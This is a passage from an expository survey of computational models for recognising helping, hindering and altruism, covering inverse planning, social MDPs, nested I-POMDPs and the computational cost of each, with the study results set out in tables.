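Suppose a heavy box blocks the left arm of the T-shaped corridor, and a co-player too weak to move it is coming to fetch the keys from the end of that arm. The demonstrator drags the box into the right arm. An observer who can assign rewards only to the demonstrator's own position has to conclude that the demonstrator likes standing in the right arm. An observer who can also assign rewards to the box's position might conclude that the demonstrator likes the box to be on the right. Both observers will predict that the demonstrator leaves the box there when the next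 co-player comes to fetch the phone from the end of the right arm, but a helper would drag it back to the left.

Adding the co-player's position to the state solves only part of the problem. A reward for the first co-player reaching the keys explains what the demonstrator did for that person, but gives the wrong prediction for the second co-player. To cover both cases, the reward has to depend on what each co-player wants.

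### A reward that depends on someone else's reward

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, write the reward of a demonstrator with a social goal as

R₁(s, a₁) = ρ Σ_a₂ π₂(a₂ | s) R₂(s, a₂) − c(a₁)

The sum is the reward the demonstrator expects the co-player to get, and c(a₁) is the cost of the demonstrator's own action. The weight ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. Its size determines how large a cost the demonstrator will accept to help or hinder.

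To use this formula, the demonstrator needs a model of how the co-player plans. In Ullman and colleagues' version, the co-player is a level-0 agent that treats other agents' moves as random, and the demonstrator is at level 1. The observer applies inverse planning to both agents at once, summing the probabilities over the co-player's possible goals. The observer didn't have to infer the co-player's goal in the trust game. The guilt parameter there also made one player's reward depend on the other's, but the observer could work out both rewards by counting the money.

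For example, suppose moving costs the demonstrator 1, staying put costs 0.1, and β = 2. The observer thinks the demonstrator is equally likely to be a helper with ρ = 3 or a hinderer with ρ = −3. The demonstrator can stay put or make a move that raises the co-player's expected reward by 0.5. For the helper, the move is worth 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and staying is worth −0.1, so the softmax gives the move a probability of 0.77. For the hinderer, the move is worth −2.5, and its probability is only 0.008. An observer who sees the move should therefore favour helping over hindering by about 94 to 1.

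| Effect of the move on the co-player's expected reward | Probability if ρ = 3 | Probability if ρ = 0 | Probability if ρ = −3 | Odds of helping to hindering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.008 | 94 to 1 |
| +0.05 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.7 to 1 |

A move that raises the co-player's expected reward by only 0.05 is weak evidence about the demonstrator's motives. The gain is too small to justify the effort of moving for any demonstrator, so even a helper would usually stay put.

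Doing nothing can also be informative. If the demonstrator could have raised the co-player's expected reward by 0.5 but stayed put, the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour of hindering over helping. An indifferent demonstrator would probably have stayed put too, so the inaction is much better evidence against helping than for hindering.

These odds hold only if the observer knows what the co-player wants. Suppose dragging the box to the right raises the co-player's expected reward by 0.5 if they want the keys and lowers it by 0.5 if they want the phone. If the observer is 90 per cent sure that the co-player wants the keys, the odds in favour of helping fall from 94 to 1 to about 8 to 1. If the observer has no idea which the co-player wants, the act is no evidence of whether the demonstrator is helping, even if the demonstrator knows what the co-player wants.

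Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, found another source of ambiguity when they used this model to animate a robot and a cube of cheese. In one animation, the robot wanted to help the cheese, but the cheese was already where it wanted to be, so the robot went to a green tile it liked and looked indifferent to the cheese. In another, the robot wanted to hinder the cheese and stood on the green tile the cheese was trying to reach, but it looked as if it might just want the tile. An observer can recognise a social goal only by seeing the demonstrator in a situation where helping, hindering and pursuing its own goals lead to different actions.

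### Comparing the model with people's judgements

Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults animations of two agents in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach either the flower or the tree, but its moves failed about 40 per cent of the time. The large agent's moves never failed, and it could push the small agent around. In half of the 24 scenarios it could also push a boulder. The researchers stopped each animation at three earlier points and at the end, making 96 clips. After each clip, participants chose one of four goals for the large agent: reaching the flower, reaching the tree, helping the small agent or hindering it.

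The main alternative to inverse planning is the theory that people recognise helping and hindering directly from patterns of movement. To test it, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the participants' judgements, using ten visual cues such as how far each agent was from each object. The table shows how closely each model's probabilities correlated with the judgements.

| Goal of the large agent | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
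|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cue model did slightly better than inverse planning on the flower and tree goals, and equally well at distinguishing social goals from those two. But it was poor at telling helping from hindering. In one scenario, the large agent stepped off an object and blocked the small agent's path to it. Participants quickly became confident that the large agent was hindering, and the inverse planning model quickly assigned hindering a high probability, but eight frames later the cue model still did not clearly favor either helping or hindering.

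The cue model also generalised poorly to new situations. When the researchers fitted it to the scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation with people's judgements was only 0.42, and it was 0.36 when they did the reverse. Moving a boulder out of someone's way looks nothing like pushing them towards a flower, although both raise the other agent's expected reward.

A defender of the perceptual theory could object that the researchers chose the wrong cues. None of the ten measured whether the large agent's pushes moved the small one closer to an object, which seems an obvious cue for helping. Better cues would probably have improved the results, but each way of helping would still have needed its own cue.

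Participants and the inverse planning model agreed on the most likely goal at the end of 23 of the 24 scenarios, and were nearly undecided in the other. They sometimes disagreed earlier in a scenario. In one, the small agent was about to enter the room with the flower when the large agent came up from below, pushed it one step closer, and then went off towards the tree. Participants treated the push as strong evidence of helping, but the model did not, because the small agent was so close to its goal that it did not need the push, as in the second row of the odds table.

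The participants may have relied on a visual cue here, since a push towards the flower looks like help whether or not it is needed. Or they may have thought that someone who goes to some trouble to give a little help must be friendly. The formula could represent this with a very large ρ, but it includes no reward for showing goodwill.

People also help when success is unlikely, as when they join a search for a ring lost on a beach. Ullman and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't capture this. Suppose finding the ring is worth 10 to its owner and an extra searcher raises the chance of finding it by one percentage point. The owner's expected reward rises by 0.1, which is worth 0.3 to a helper with ρ = 3. Searching costs 0.9 more than staying put, so the model's helper usually doesn't search. To an observer, joining the search is therefore less than 3 times as likely under helping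 as under hindering. The researchers suggest letting the helper's reward also depend on the co-player's value function, which measures how good the co-player's prospects are. A helper could then be rewarded at every step for keeping those prospects slightly better, whether or not anyone finds the ring.

### What the helper knows

Intentionally helping someone get what they want requires some idea of what that is. *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues, 2013) tested whether 10-month-old infants take this into account. The helpful and unhelpful puppets made the same movements, so the study also avoids the problem of choosing the right visual cues.

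Infants first watched a lion puppet reach through a wall four times and grasp the same toy each time, either a duck or a flower. Doors then blocked the openings in the wall. Two elephant puppets took turns lifting a door for the lion. One always lifted the door to the toy the lion had grasped before, and the second lifted the door to the other toy. An experimenter then held out both elephants and noted which one the infant reached for.

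The researchers varied what happened while the lion was grasping its toy:

| Toys available to the lion | Elephants present | Infants who chose the elephant that gave access to the familiar toy |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Yes | 24 of 30 |
| Two | No | 14 of 30 |
| One | Yes | 14 of 30 |

Infants preferred one elephant only when the lion had shown a preference and the elephants had seen it. If infants had liked whichever elephant got the lion its favourite toy, they should have shown the same preference in the second row. If they had liked whichever elephant let the lion repeat an earlier action, they should have shown it in all three rows.

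Hamlin and colleagues also built an inverse planning model of the experiment. In the model, each elephant infers the lion's preference from what it has seen, and the infant infers from the elephant's choice of door whether it is helping, hindering or neither. An elephant that saw nothing doesn't know which toy the lion prefers, so the infant can't infer its intentions from its choice of door. The inference is nested because the infant reasons about what the elephant could have worked out about the lion.

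The evidence that infants track the elephants' knowledge depends on the second row. The full model predicts an even split there, while a model that ignores the elephants' knowledge predicts that about three-quarters of infants will choose the elephant that gave access to the familiar toy. The results were 187 times as likely under the full model when the other model was set to predict exactly three-quarters. When the researchers allowed that model to predict any proportion above half, the ratio fell to 5.8, which is only moderate support from a group of 30 infants.

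Psychologists also disagree about the earlier experiments on which this study builds. In those experiments, infants watched one character push a climber up a hill and another push it down, and most then chose the one that had pushed it up. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) argues that infants may have been responding to conspicuous events in the display, such as the climber bouncing after the helper pushed it up. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared bouncing with a social cue, whether the climber was looking towards the top of the hill, and concluded that the climber's gaze drives the preference. The bouncing explanation doesn't apply to the elephants, but it is too early to treat infants' understanding of helping as settled.

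### Helping someone who is helping someone else

The lion and the small agent in the maze had no social goals, but a co-player often does, as when a nurse assists a surgeon who is trying to save a patient. *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) extends the MDP to such cases. Each agent's reward combines a physical goal, such as moving a log to a building site, with a social goal that depends on its estimate of another agent's reward.

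If two agents want to help each other, their reward definitions could become circular, since each one's reward would contain the other's. Social MDPs avoid this problem by using levels. A level-0 agent has only a physical goal. A level-1 agent can help or hinder others but assumes they have only physical goals, while a level-2 agent recognises that they may have social goals too.

If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two agents' physical goals, a level-2 agent that wants to cooperate has the reward

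R₁ = r₁ + (estimated R₂)

If a cooperative agent thinks the other agent also wants to cooperate, its estimate of R₂ is r₂ + r₁, so its own reward becomes 2r₁ + r₂. It now gives its own goal twice as much weight as the other agent's, because the other agent wants it to succeed. If it thinks the other agent wants to hinder it, the estimate is r₂ − r₁, and its reward becomes r₂. It then ignores its own goal and pursues only the other agent's, which few people would do for someone who was trying to stop them.

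*Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (2021) extends the model to three more kinds of interaction: competition, coercion and exchange. The meaning of each can depend on the other agent's intentions. For example, an agent that wants to exchange gives some weight to the other's goal only if it thinks the other is willing to exchange too.

The researchers used the extended model to generate 72 animations of two robots on a grid. They then asked 12 people and three computer models to identify the interaction the yellow robot intended. The table shows the proportion they got right.

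| Interaction | People | Extended social MDP | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Conflict | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Competition | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Coercion | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Exchange | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The extended model had the advantage of judging animations it had generated itself. Ullman-style inverse planning was designed to recognise only helping and hindering, so its poor results on the last three rows are unsurprising. On helping and hindering, it scored seven or eight points below the extended model. People recognised competition only 62 per cent of the time, which suggests that the extended model's definition of competing differs from the ordinary one.

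Tejwani and colleagues state that agents in an interactive POMDP cannot reason about each other's reward functions, and so cannot represent social interactions. This seems mistaken, because the frame in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's model includes the co-player's reward function, and their definition lets the demonstrator's reward depend on the co-player's model. Social MDPs are better understood as a simpler special case of interactive POMDPs, in which every agent sees the whole physical state and is uncertain only about the others' goals.

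### Hinderers who look helpful

Agents in the maze could pursue social goals openly because the small agent never reasoned about the large one's goals. If the other agent does reason about them, a hinderer may do better by seeming friendly. *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2026) models such agents in a game where a red agent tries to reach a star before time runs out. A blue agent has no destination and wants red either to succeed or to fail. The agents take turns, and only blue can move boxes, once per game.

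The model has four levels:

- Level-0 red plans its route and ignores blue's intentions.
- Level-1 blue tries to help or hinder level-0 red.
- Level-2 red works out from blue's moves whether blue is helping, and plans accordingly. It may wait for blue to clear a path, for example.
- Level-3 blue tries to help or hinder level-2 red, and knows that red is judging it.

Level-3 blue also has what Wu and colleagues call a presentational goal. Its reward includes a term for how helpful red currently thinks blue is, multiplied by a second weight. A blue agent with a negative social weight and a positive presentational weight wants red to fail but to believe that blue is trying to help. In one scenario, blue walks to a box in red's way and picks it up, then leaves it where it was. Red has to turn back and runs out of time.

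Blue hinders red here by changing what red expects, without moving the box. An observer who looked only for physical interference would miss this, but participants recognised blue's real intentions and often commented on how blue had tried to appear. To infer the social goal, the model considers every combination of social and presentational goals, then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that include each social goal.

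### Intention and the difference made

Inverse planning infers what the demonstrator was trying to do, but an attempt to help can fail or backfire. Wu and colleagues give the example of a small child who wants to help with the shopping but slows the parent down. Deciding whether the child actually helped requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the child had stayed at home.

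The model makes this comparison by removing blue and simulating red's journey again many times. In each simulation, red tends to follow its actual path at first and then chooses its own way with some softmax noise. The proportion of simulations that end differently from the real game measures how much difference blue made. The model predicts how responsible people will hold blue for the outcome by taking a weighted sum of this measure and the probability that blue intended it.

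In the first experiment, 200 people watched 30 games between level-0 red and level-1 blue. Each group of 50 judged one of four things: blue's intention, whether red would have succeeded without blue, how much effort blue had made, or how responsible blue was. The model's estimates correlated with people's judgements at 0.93 for intention and 0.97 for what would have happened without blue.

The second experiment used 24 games between level-2 red and level-3 blue, including games in which blue only pretended to help. Its 150 participants were split into three groups because the researchers dropped the question about effort. The table shows how well different combinations of the other groups' judgements predicted responsibility in each experiment.

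| Predictors of responsibility | Correlation, experiment 1 | Correlation, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and difference made | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Difference made only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Effort and difference made | 0.74 | – |
| Outcome, steps taken and box moves | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The last row is a perceptual shortcut that uses only what a viewer can count on the screen. It was the worst predictor in both experiments and got worse when blue could deceive red. Effort was a poor proxy for intention because an agent can work just as hard to prevent an outcome as to cause it.

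Intention and difference both mattered throughout, but their relative importance changed. Suppose red fails. The fitted equations then predict the following responsibility ratings for blue, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| How sure people are that blue wanted red to fail | How sure they are that red would have succeeded without blue | Blue's responsibility, experiment 1 | Blue's responsibility, experiment 2 |
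|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 87 | 89 |
| 90 | 10 | 67 | 45 |
| 10 | 90 | 32 | 59 |

In the first experiment, people blamed an ineffective hinderer about twice as much as a well-meaning agent who got in the way. In the second, they blamed the well-meaning agent more. The combined model was the best fit for 30 of the 50 people in the first experiment but only 14 in the second, where a model using intention alone or difference alone fitted most people's ratings better. Wu and colleagues suggest that participants found intention and difference harder to judge when the agents were more sophisticated, and so may have differed in which they relied on. The combined model describes the average judgement well, but many people may use only one of the two.

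The third experiment tested when people also blame the agent who was helped or hindered. One hundred people watched red fail, and half of them had first seen the same pair play an earlier round. In some pairs, blue had helped red succeed in the first round and offered the same help again, but red took a different route. In others, blue blocked red in the same way twice. People who had seen the first round gave red an average responsibility rating of 72.7, compared with 44.0 from those who hadn't. They rated blue lower, at 49.9 compared with 59.5.

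In the model, red's rating depends on whether red would have succeeded if it had drawn the right conclusion about blue from the first round. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.79. People who saw blue hinder red twice disagreed more about blue's intentions than people who saw this once, a result that was harder to explain.

Wu and colleagues make their comparison by removing blue from the game. One could instead replace blue with an ordinary, reasonable agent, which might give a different answer. They also consider only whether red reaches the star, so they miss the difference blue makes by doubling the length of red's journey without preventing it.

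An observer who wants to know the demonstrator's goals should infer its intention and treat the outcome only as a clue. If the observer labelled every game in which red failed as hindering, they would infer a negative ρ for the well-meaning agent who got in the way. They would then expect that agent to keep obstructing others, even after it had learned how to help.

### Separating altruism from personal taste

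Blue wanted nothing for itself, but most people have goals of their own alongside their feelings about others. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent *i* in a group of *n* the reward

R_i = r_i + λ_i / (n − 1) × (sum of the others' r)

Here r_i is the agent's intrinsic reward, or what it wants for itself, and λ_i is its altruism. An agent with λ_i = 0 is selfish, one with λ_i = 1 cares about the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with λ_i = −1 wants to lower that average as much as it wants to raise its own reward.

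A kind act and a selfish one can look the same. Suppose a cook keeps passing onions to a colleague, and an observer infers from how reliably she does so that passing one is worth 1.2 to her. The observer also knows that each onion is worth 2 to the colleague. The cook might enjoy passing onions and be indifferent to the colleague (r = 1.2, λ = 0), or she might be indifferent to passing onions but care about the colleague (r = 0, λ = 0.6). The observer can't determine which is true by watching more shifts with the same colleague.

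Observing the cook with a different colleague can separate how much she enjoys passing onions (r) from how altruistic she is (λ). If onions are worth only 0.5 to the new colleague, and passing one now appears to be worth 0.6 to the cook, then r + 2λ = 1.2 and r + 0.5λ = 0.6. The only solution is r = 0.4 and λ = 0.4, so she enjoys passing onions a little and is also somewhat altruistic.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this result, in which the observer must infer everyone's intrinsic rewards at once. The observer can determine each agent's altruism exactly, and their intrinsic rewards up to a constant, if the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium and the observer sees each of them in two groups that change the transition probabilities differently enough. When there is one more agent than the game has places, three groups in total can be enough.

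They tested this on simulated agents in random three-player games with 512 states, scaling the errors so that random guessing would score 1. Their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 when given behaviour from four different groups, but 0.352 when given the same amount from a single group. MA-AIRL, the adversarial method developed by Yu and colleagues, scored 3.3, much worse than guessing, though it was given only one group. Another of the researchers' own methods did nearly as well with one group (0.059) as with four (0.040), so a single group can sometimes work in practice. That method assumes that the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, which these simulated agents were.

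A second test used a small kitchen based on the game Overcooked. Three chefs worked in pairs, and all were selfish or slightly spiteful, with λ between −0.25 and 0. The method inferred what each chef wanted from their behaviour, and the researchers used this to build an AI partner with any level of altruism they chose. When the method had data from all three pairs, the partner behaved almost exactly as it would have with the chefs' true rewards. If the estimates confuse spite with personal taste, an AI meant to be altruistic may give a chef what the chef's spiteful behaviour seemed to be aimed at, and end up working against that chef.

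These results depend on strong assumptions. The agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, so they have nothing to learn about one another. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume a unique equilibrium, though the one-lane bridge has more than one, and they assume that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. A cook who helps her friends and obstructs her rivals has no single λ, so comparing how she behaves with a friend and with a rival would mislead the observer about both her altruism and her tastes.

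### Benchmarks of social scenes

Researchers have also tested whether computer programs can recognise helping and hindering in video. *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) is a set of 500 short, computer-generated animations of two agents moving objects around a simulated physical space. Each agent sees only part of the scene and either has a physical goal or wants to help or hinder the other. The task is to identify both agents' goals and whether their relationship is friendly, adversarial or neutral.

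| | Goals identified correctly | Relationships identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 99% |
| Inverse planning (SIMPLE) | 87% | 88% |
| Neural network for group activities | 41% | 77% |
| Neural network for relations between people | 49% | 61% |

SIMPLE, the researchers' inverse planning program, guesses the agents' goals, relationship and strengths, simulates what would happen, and compares the result with the video. It then revises its guesses, focusing on the parts of the video where the simulation didn't match. It had a considerable advantage over the neural networks because it used the same planner and physics engine that had generated the videos. The networks had to learn everything from 320 examples, and their designs are now several years old.

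Real behaviour may also be harder to interpret than simulated behaviour. When Netanyahu and colleagues had people control the agents, viewers still identified 97 per cent of the goals, but their accuracy in identifying relationships fell from 99 to 92 per cent.

Later benchmarks test general-purpose models that process both images and language. According to *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025), such models did much worse on MuMA-ToM, a 2024 benchmark, than a program that combined a language model with inverse planning for several agents. In *SoMi-ToM*, Fan (2025) used scenes from the video game Minecraft in which agents either collaborate or obstruct each other. Models answer questions about the state of the game as it unfolds and, after the whole video, about the agents' goals and behaviour. Fan concluded that models still needed to get better at understanding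 complex social interactions.

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, August 2026) tested 13 models, 11 of which could process images, as participants in cooperative and competitive scenes. The models had to communicate through speech, movement, gaze and facial expression. Most could not produce movements and glances that pointed consistently in the right direction. Even when one agent gave a clear signal, the other failed to interpret it and respond. Instructing the models to reason about other minds to a particular depth did not reliably change their behaviour in the expected way. The test mainly measures whether a model can act on its understanding of another agent, so a model could fail it and still recognise helping or hindering as a spectator.

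## The computational cost of nested models

To recognise a hinderer who pretends to help, an observer has to model what the hinderer thinks the other agent believes. In an interactive POMDP, predicting an agent means solving its planning problem, and each layer of belief nests further planning problems inside those above it. The computation required grows so quickly that it often determines which models an observer can use.

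### Counting the planning problems

Suppose a level-3 demonstrator considers 10 possible models of the co-player. Each describes a level-2 agent who considers 10 models of the demonstrator, and so on down to level 0. A level-0 model is an ordinary POMDP, and solving it gives probabilities for that agent's actions. The observer can use these probabilities to average over the actions in the transition function of the level-1 model above, which then also becomes an ordinary POMDP. The observer repeats this at each level until only the demonstrator's own problem remains.

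| Level | Agent being modelled | POMDPs to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Co-player | 1,000 |
| 1 | Demonstrator | 100 |
| 2 | Co-player | 10 |
| 3 | Demonstrator | 1 |

With M models at each level, a level-*l* demonstrator requires solving 1 + M + … + M^l POMDPs, which is 1,111 when M = 10 and *l* = 3. The last term is by far the largest, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi put the number of POMDPs on the order of M^l.

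An observer who tests 50 reward functions in this way needs about 55,000 solutions if they have to solve every level again for each reward function, as they must when the co-player knows the demonstrator's rewards. If the demonstrator's beliefs about the co-player don't depend on the demonstrator's own rewards, the observer can solve the three lower levels once and only the top level 50 times, for a total of 1,160 solutions. Both totals apply when each model has its own list of lower-level models. If all the models at a level shared one list, 31 solutions would be enough for one reward function.

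Each of these problems can be hard on its own. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi state that an interactive POMDP with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Every known method for solving a PSPACE-hard problem takes exponential time in the worst case. With an unlimited number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no program can determine in every case whether some plan yields more than a given reward.

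Both results already hold for a single agent who cannot see the whole state. Nesting increases the number of hard problems, but for a fixed number of levels it does not make them harder in kind. The results concern exact solutions in the worst case. If future rewards are discounted, value iteration can approximate the exact solution to any desired accuracy, though each step may require a lot of computation.

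### Three sources of growth

*Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) attributes the amount of computation interactive POMDPs require to three "curses": the size of the belief space, the length of the history and the depth of nesting.

In the tiger game, a level-0 player's belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 player's belief takes two curves, one for each position of the tiger, which show how likely each possible belief of the co-player is. A level-2 player needs a probability distribution over pairs of curves. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* proves that a computable belief at level 2 or above cannot assign a probability to every lower-level belief, because a curve can have any shape and describing it may take any number of parameters. Programs therefore have to use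 only simple shapes.

The length of the history matters because a plan has to cover everything the player might do and observe. With three actions and six possible observations, a player in the tiger game can reach 18 different beliefs by the second turn, 324 by the third and over 100,000 by the fifth. The co-player's possible histories also multiply. If the demonstrator starts with 10 models of a co-player who hears a growl from the left or right on each turn, there may be 20 models after one turn and 320 after five. Doshi, Zeng and Chen point out in *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs* that the demonstrator's problem grows with both agents' histories. Nesting makes this worse because the co-player's own models branch too.

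Additional agents multiply the possibilities at each level. A demonstrator with 10 models for each of five co-players has 100,000 combinations to consider.

### Sampling beliefs

The interactive particle filter, the forerunner of Han and Gmytrasiewicz's sampling method, represents a belief as a set of particles. Each particle combines a guess at the physical state with a model of the co-player. If the co-player has nested beliefs, that model contains its own set of particles.

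*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods* compares the filter with a method that evaluates beliefs at evenly spaced points on a grid. The table shows how long one belief update takes in the tiger game with 1,000 particles or grid points.

| Level of the belief | Particle filter | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 seconds | 85 seconds |
| 2 | 11 minutes 41 seconds | 77 minutes 3 seconds |

The filter took about 2,100 times as long at level 2 as at level 1, because each of its 1,000 particles then contained another 1,000. Its advantage over the grid fell from a factor of about 260 to less than 7. The experiments ran on a Pentium 4, so a modern computer would be far quicker, but adding a level would have the same effect.

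Sampling beliefs does not shorten the history. With sampled beliefs, a level-1 plan took 1.4 seconds for two turns and 19 minutes for four, and the program ran out of memory at five. When the researchers also sampled the observations the player might receive, the program could plan seven turns ahead in 12 minutes. Sampling observations resembles the tree search used for the trust game. It helped much less in a problem in which a drone searched for a target, because the drone had only three possible observations and the samples usually included most of them.

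Approximating beliefs with particles reduces accuracy by an amount that is hard to bound. With two turns left, the level-1 player's worst observed loss was 5.6 points with 100 particles and zero with 1,000. The proven limits were much looser, at 65 and 42 points. The researchers found no useful limit for level 2 and above, because a slight error in the co-player's belief can change the co-player's best action, as at the one-lane bridge.

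### Merging models that predict the same behaviour

A demonstrator who cares only about the physical state just has to predict what the co-player will do. If two models of the co-player predict the same behaviour whatever happens, the demonstrator can treat them as one and add their probabilities. On the last turn of the tiger game, the co-player's infinitely many possible beliefs reduce to three groups, one for each action.

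With more turns left, two models belong in the same group only if they predict the same action after every possible sequence of observations. Checking this exactly requires solving all the models, which is the computation that grouping was meant to avoid. Agents with similar beliefs usually behave alike, so Doshi and colleagues group the models by how close their beliefs are and keep a fixed number of representatives. This stops the number of models from growing over time, but the program still generates all the new models at each step before discarding most of them.

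In *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, Zeng and Doshi (2014) avoid this by working out in advance which models would lead to new behaviour and updating only those. Their program also skips solving any model whose belief is very close to that of a model it has already solved. It ran about ten times as fast as the earlier grouping method, with a similar loss of reward.

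Another method merges all the models that predict the same next action, even if their later predictions differ. The number of groups therefore cannot exceed the number of actions, which is three in the tiger game. But models in the same group may belong to different groups on the next turn, so the program can only estimate how likely each group is to turn into another. The result is exact under certain conditions and approximate otherwise.

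Merging is unsafe if the demonstrator cares what the co-player thinks. In Wu and colleagues' game, the blue agent wanted the red agent to believe that blue was helping. Two models of red might predict the same moves but differ on whether red trusts blue, and that difference would matter to blue. Merging models of the demonstrator also needs care. A player who always listens may fear tigers or enjoy listening. Merging these two explanations loses nothing as long as the situation stays the same, but the observer should keep a record of both because they predict different behaviour if someone removes the tiger.

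### Assuming that everyone can see the state

Hoang and Low reduce the computation needed by assuming that the co-player sees the whole physical state and thinks everyone else does too. The co-player's planning problem then becomes a nested MDP, a stack of MDPs based on the cognitive hierarchy model, in which the level-0 agent expects the other agents to move at random.

Because no agent has private information, the program needs only one policy per agent and level, which it can reuse wherever that policy appears. A level-3 agent requires only six MDPs: the co-player's at levels 0, 1 and 2, and the agent's own at levels 0, 1 and 3. The time required is proportional to *kh*|S|², where *k* is the agent's level, *h* the number of steps and |S| the number of states. Doubling *k* therefore only doubles the time.

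The agent using this model may still be unable to see everything, so Hoang and Low's I-POMDP Lite combines a POMDP for the agent with a nested MDP for the co-player. They compared it with a standard approximate interactive POMDP in a zero-sum game with 10 states. The table shows average rewards over 1,000 contests against two kinds of level-0 opponent.

| Method | Steps planned ahead | Planning time | Opponent with a limited view | Opponent who sees everything |
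|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive POMDP | 2 | 177 seconds | 13.3 | −37.9 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 24 seconds | 17.4 | 24.7 |

The interactive POMDP ran out of memory when planning three steps ahead. I-POMDP Lite did better even against the opponent with a limited view, even though that opponent fits the interactive POMDP's assumptions exactly. Hoang and Low attribute this partly to I-POMDP Lite's longer planning horizon. They also prove that the reward I-POMDP Lite loses by mispredicting the opponent is at most proportional to the prediction error.

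These results are about earning rewards, but an observer may need what the simpler model leaves out. In a nested MDP, the co-player cannot be wrong about the physical state, and the demonstrator cannot change what the co-player believes. An observer using this model would again wrongly conclude that Theo uses his horn because he likes the noise.

### Counting people instead of tracking them

The effect of a crowd often depends on how many people take each action, not on which people take it. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2015) uses this property, called anonymity, to plan for a police force that has to keep order at three protest sites. Each protester has four possible actions, so 1,000 protesters can act in 4^1000 ways, a number with over 600 digits. If only the number of people taking each action matters, there are about 168 million cases. The total falls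 to 1,001 if the police at one site need only know how many people are protesting there.

The police also have to distinguish peaceful protesters from disruptive ones, so the program counts each type separately. The table shows how long planning three steps ahead took with and without counting.

| Protesters | Tracking each person | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 3 | 38 seconds | 17 seconds |
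| 4 | 223 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 5 | 2,480 seconds | 18 seconds |

The two methods produced plans of equal value because counting loses no information that affects the outcome. Sonu and colleagues also sampled observations, which let them plan for more than 1,000 protesters in 4.5 hours.

The method assumes that, given the physical state, the police learn nothing about one protester's model from knowing another's. It therefore cannot directly represent a group that has agreed on a plan. It also does not reduce the computation needed for deeper nesting or a longer history. Counting suits a demonstrator who faces a crowd of strangers, but not one playing a trust game, which depends on what one particular partner thinks.

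### Training a network to suggest hypotheses

The methods so far save time by simplifying the problem. Another approach is to do much of the computation in advance. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) trains neural networks on simulated behaviour to suggest which hypotheses are worth checking. The program then evaluates only those hypotheses, using an ordinary planning model.

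In one test, a helping-and-hindering task, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks next to each other, so she has 45 possible goals. Bob wants to help or hinder her but has to work out her goal from her movements. An observer watches them both and has to decide which Bob is doing. An exhaustive search evaluates 90 combinations of Alice's goal and Bob's, but with the network's suggestions, evaluating six was enough for about the same accuracy.

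The network did not have to be very accurate, because its suggestions only had to include the right goal often enough for the planning model to identify it. On its own, the network identified Alice's goal about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. The program was much less accurate when it chose hypotheses at random instead. A network trained to infer Bob's intentions directly, without any planning model, was also much less accurate.

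In a second test, three simulated cars met at a junction where buildings and other cars blocked the drivers' views. Drivers could honk if they thought another driver had not seen a car. The observer had to predict each driver's next action. Checking nine of 72 hypotheses was about as accurate as checking them all. In one example, the program correctly predicted a honk because it inferred that the green car's driver thought the red car's driver was unaware of them. The network trained to predict actions directly never predicted a honk correctly. Jha and colleagues' method also worked well with a fourth car, and with a driver who paid no attention to the others, although neither case was in its networks' training data.

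Considering fewer models at each level saves the most computation when there are several levels. If a network could reduce the number of models at each level from 10 to 2, a level-3 demonstrator would require 15 solutions instead of 1,111. But Jha and colleagues tested only up to level 2, and training the network also takes computation. In the block-moving task, they generated the training examples with the exact method that the network was meant to replace. Training is worthwhile for an observer who will watch thousands of similar encounters, but not for one who wants to understand a single unusual encounter.

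### Language models as a source of hypotheses

All these methods need someone to write down the possible states, actions and goals beforehand. A language model can instead propose hypotheses about a situation described in ordinary prose. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called thought-tracing, which uses a language model to run something like a particle filter. Each particle is a short description of what a person is thinking.

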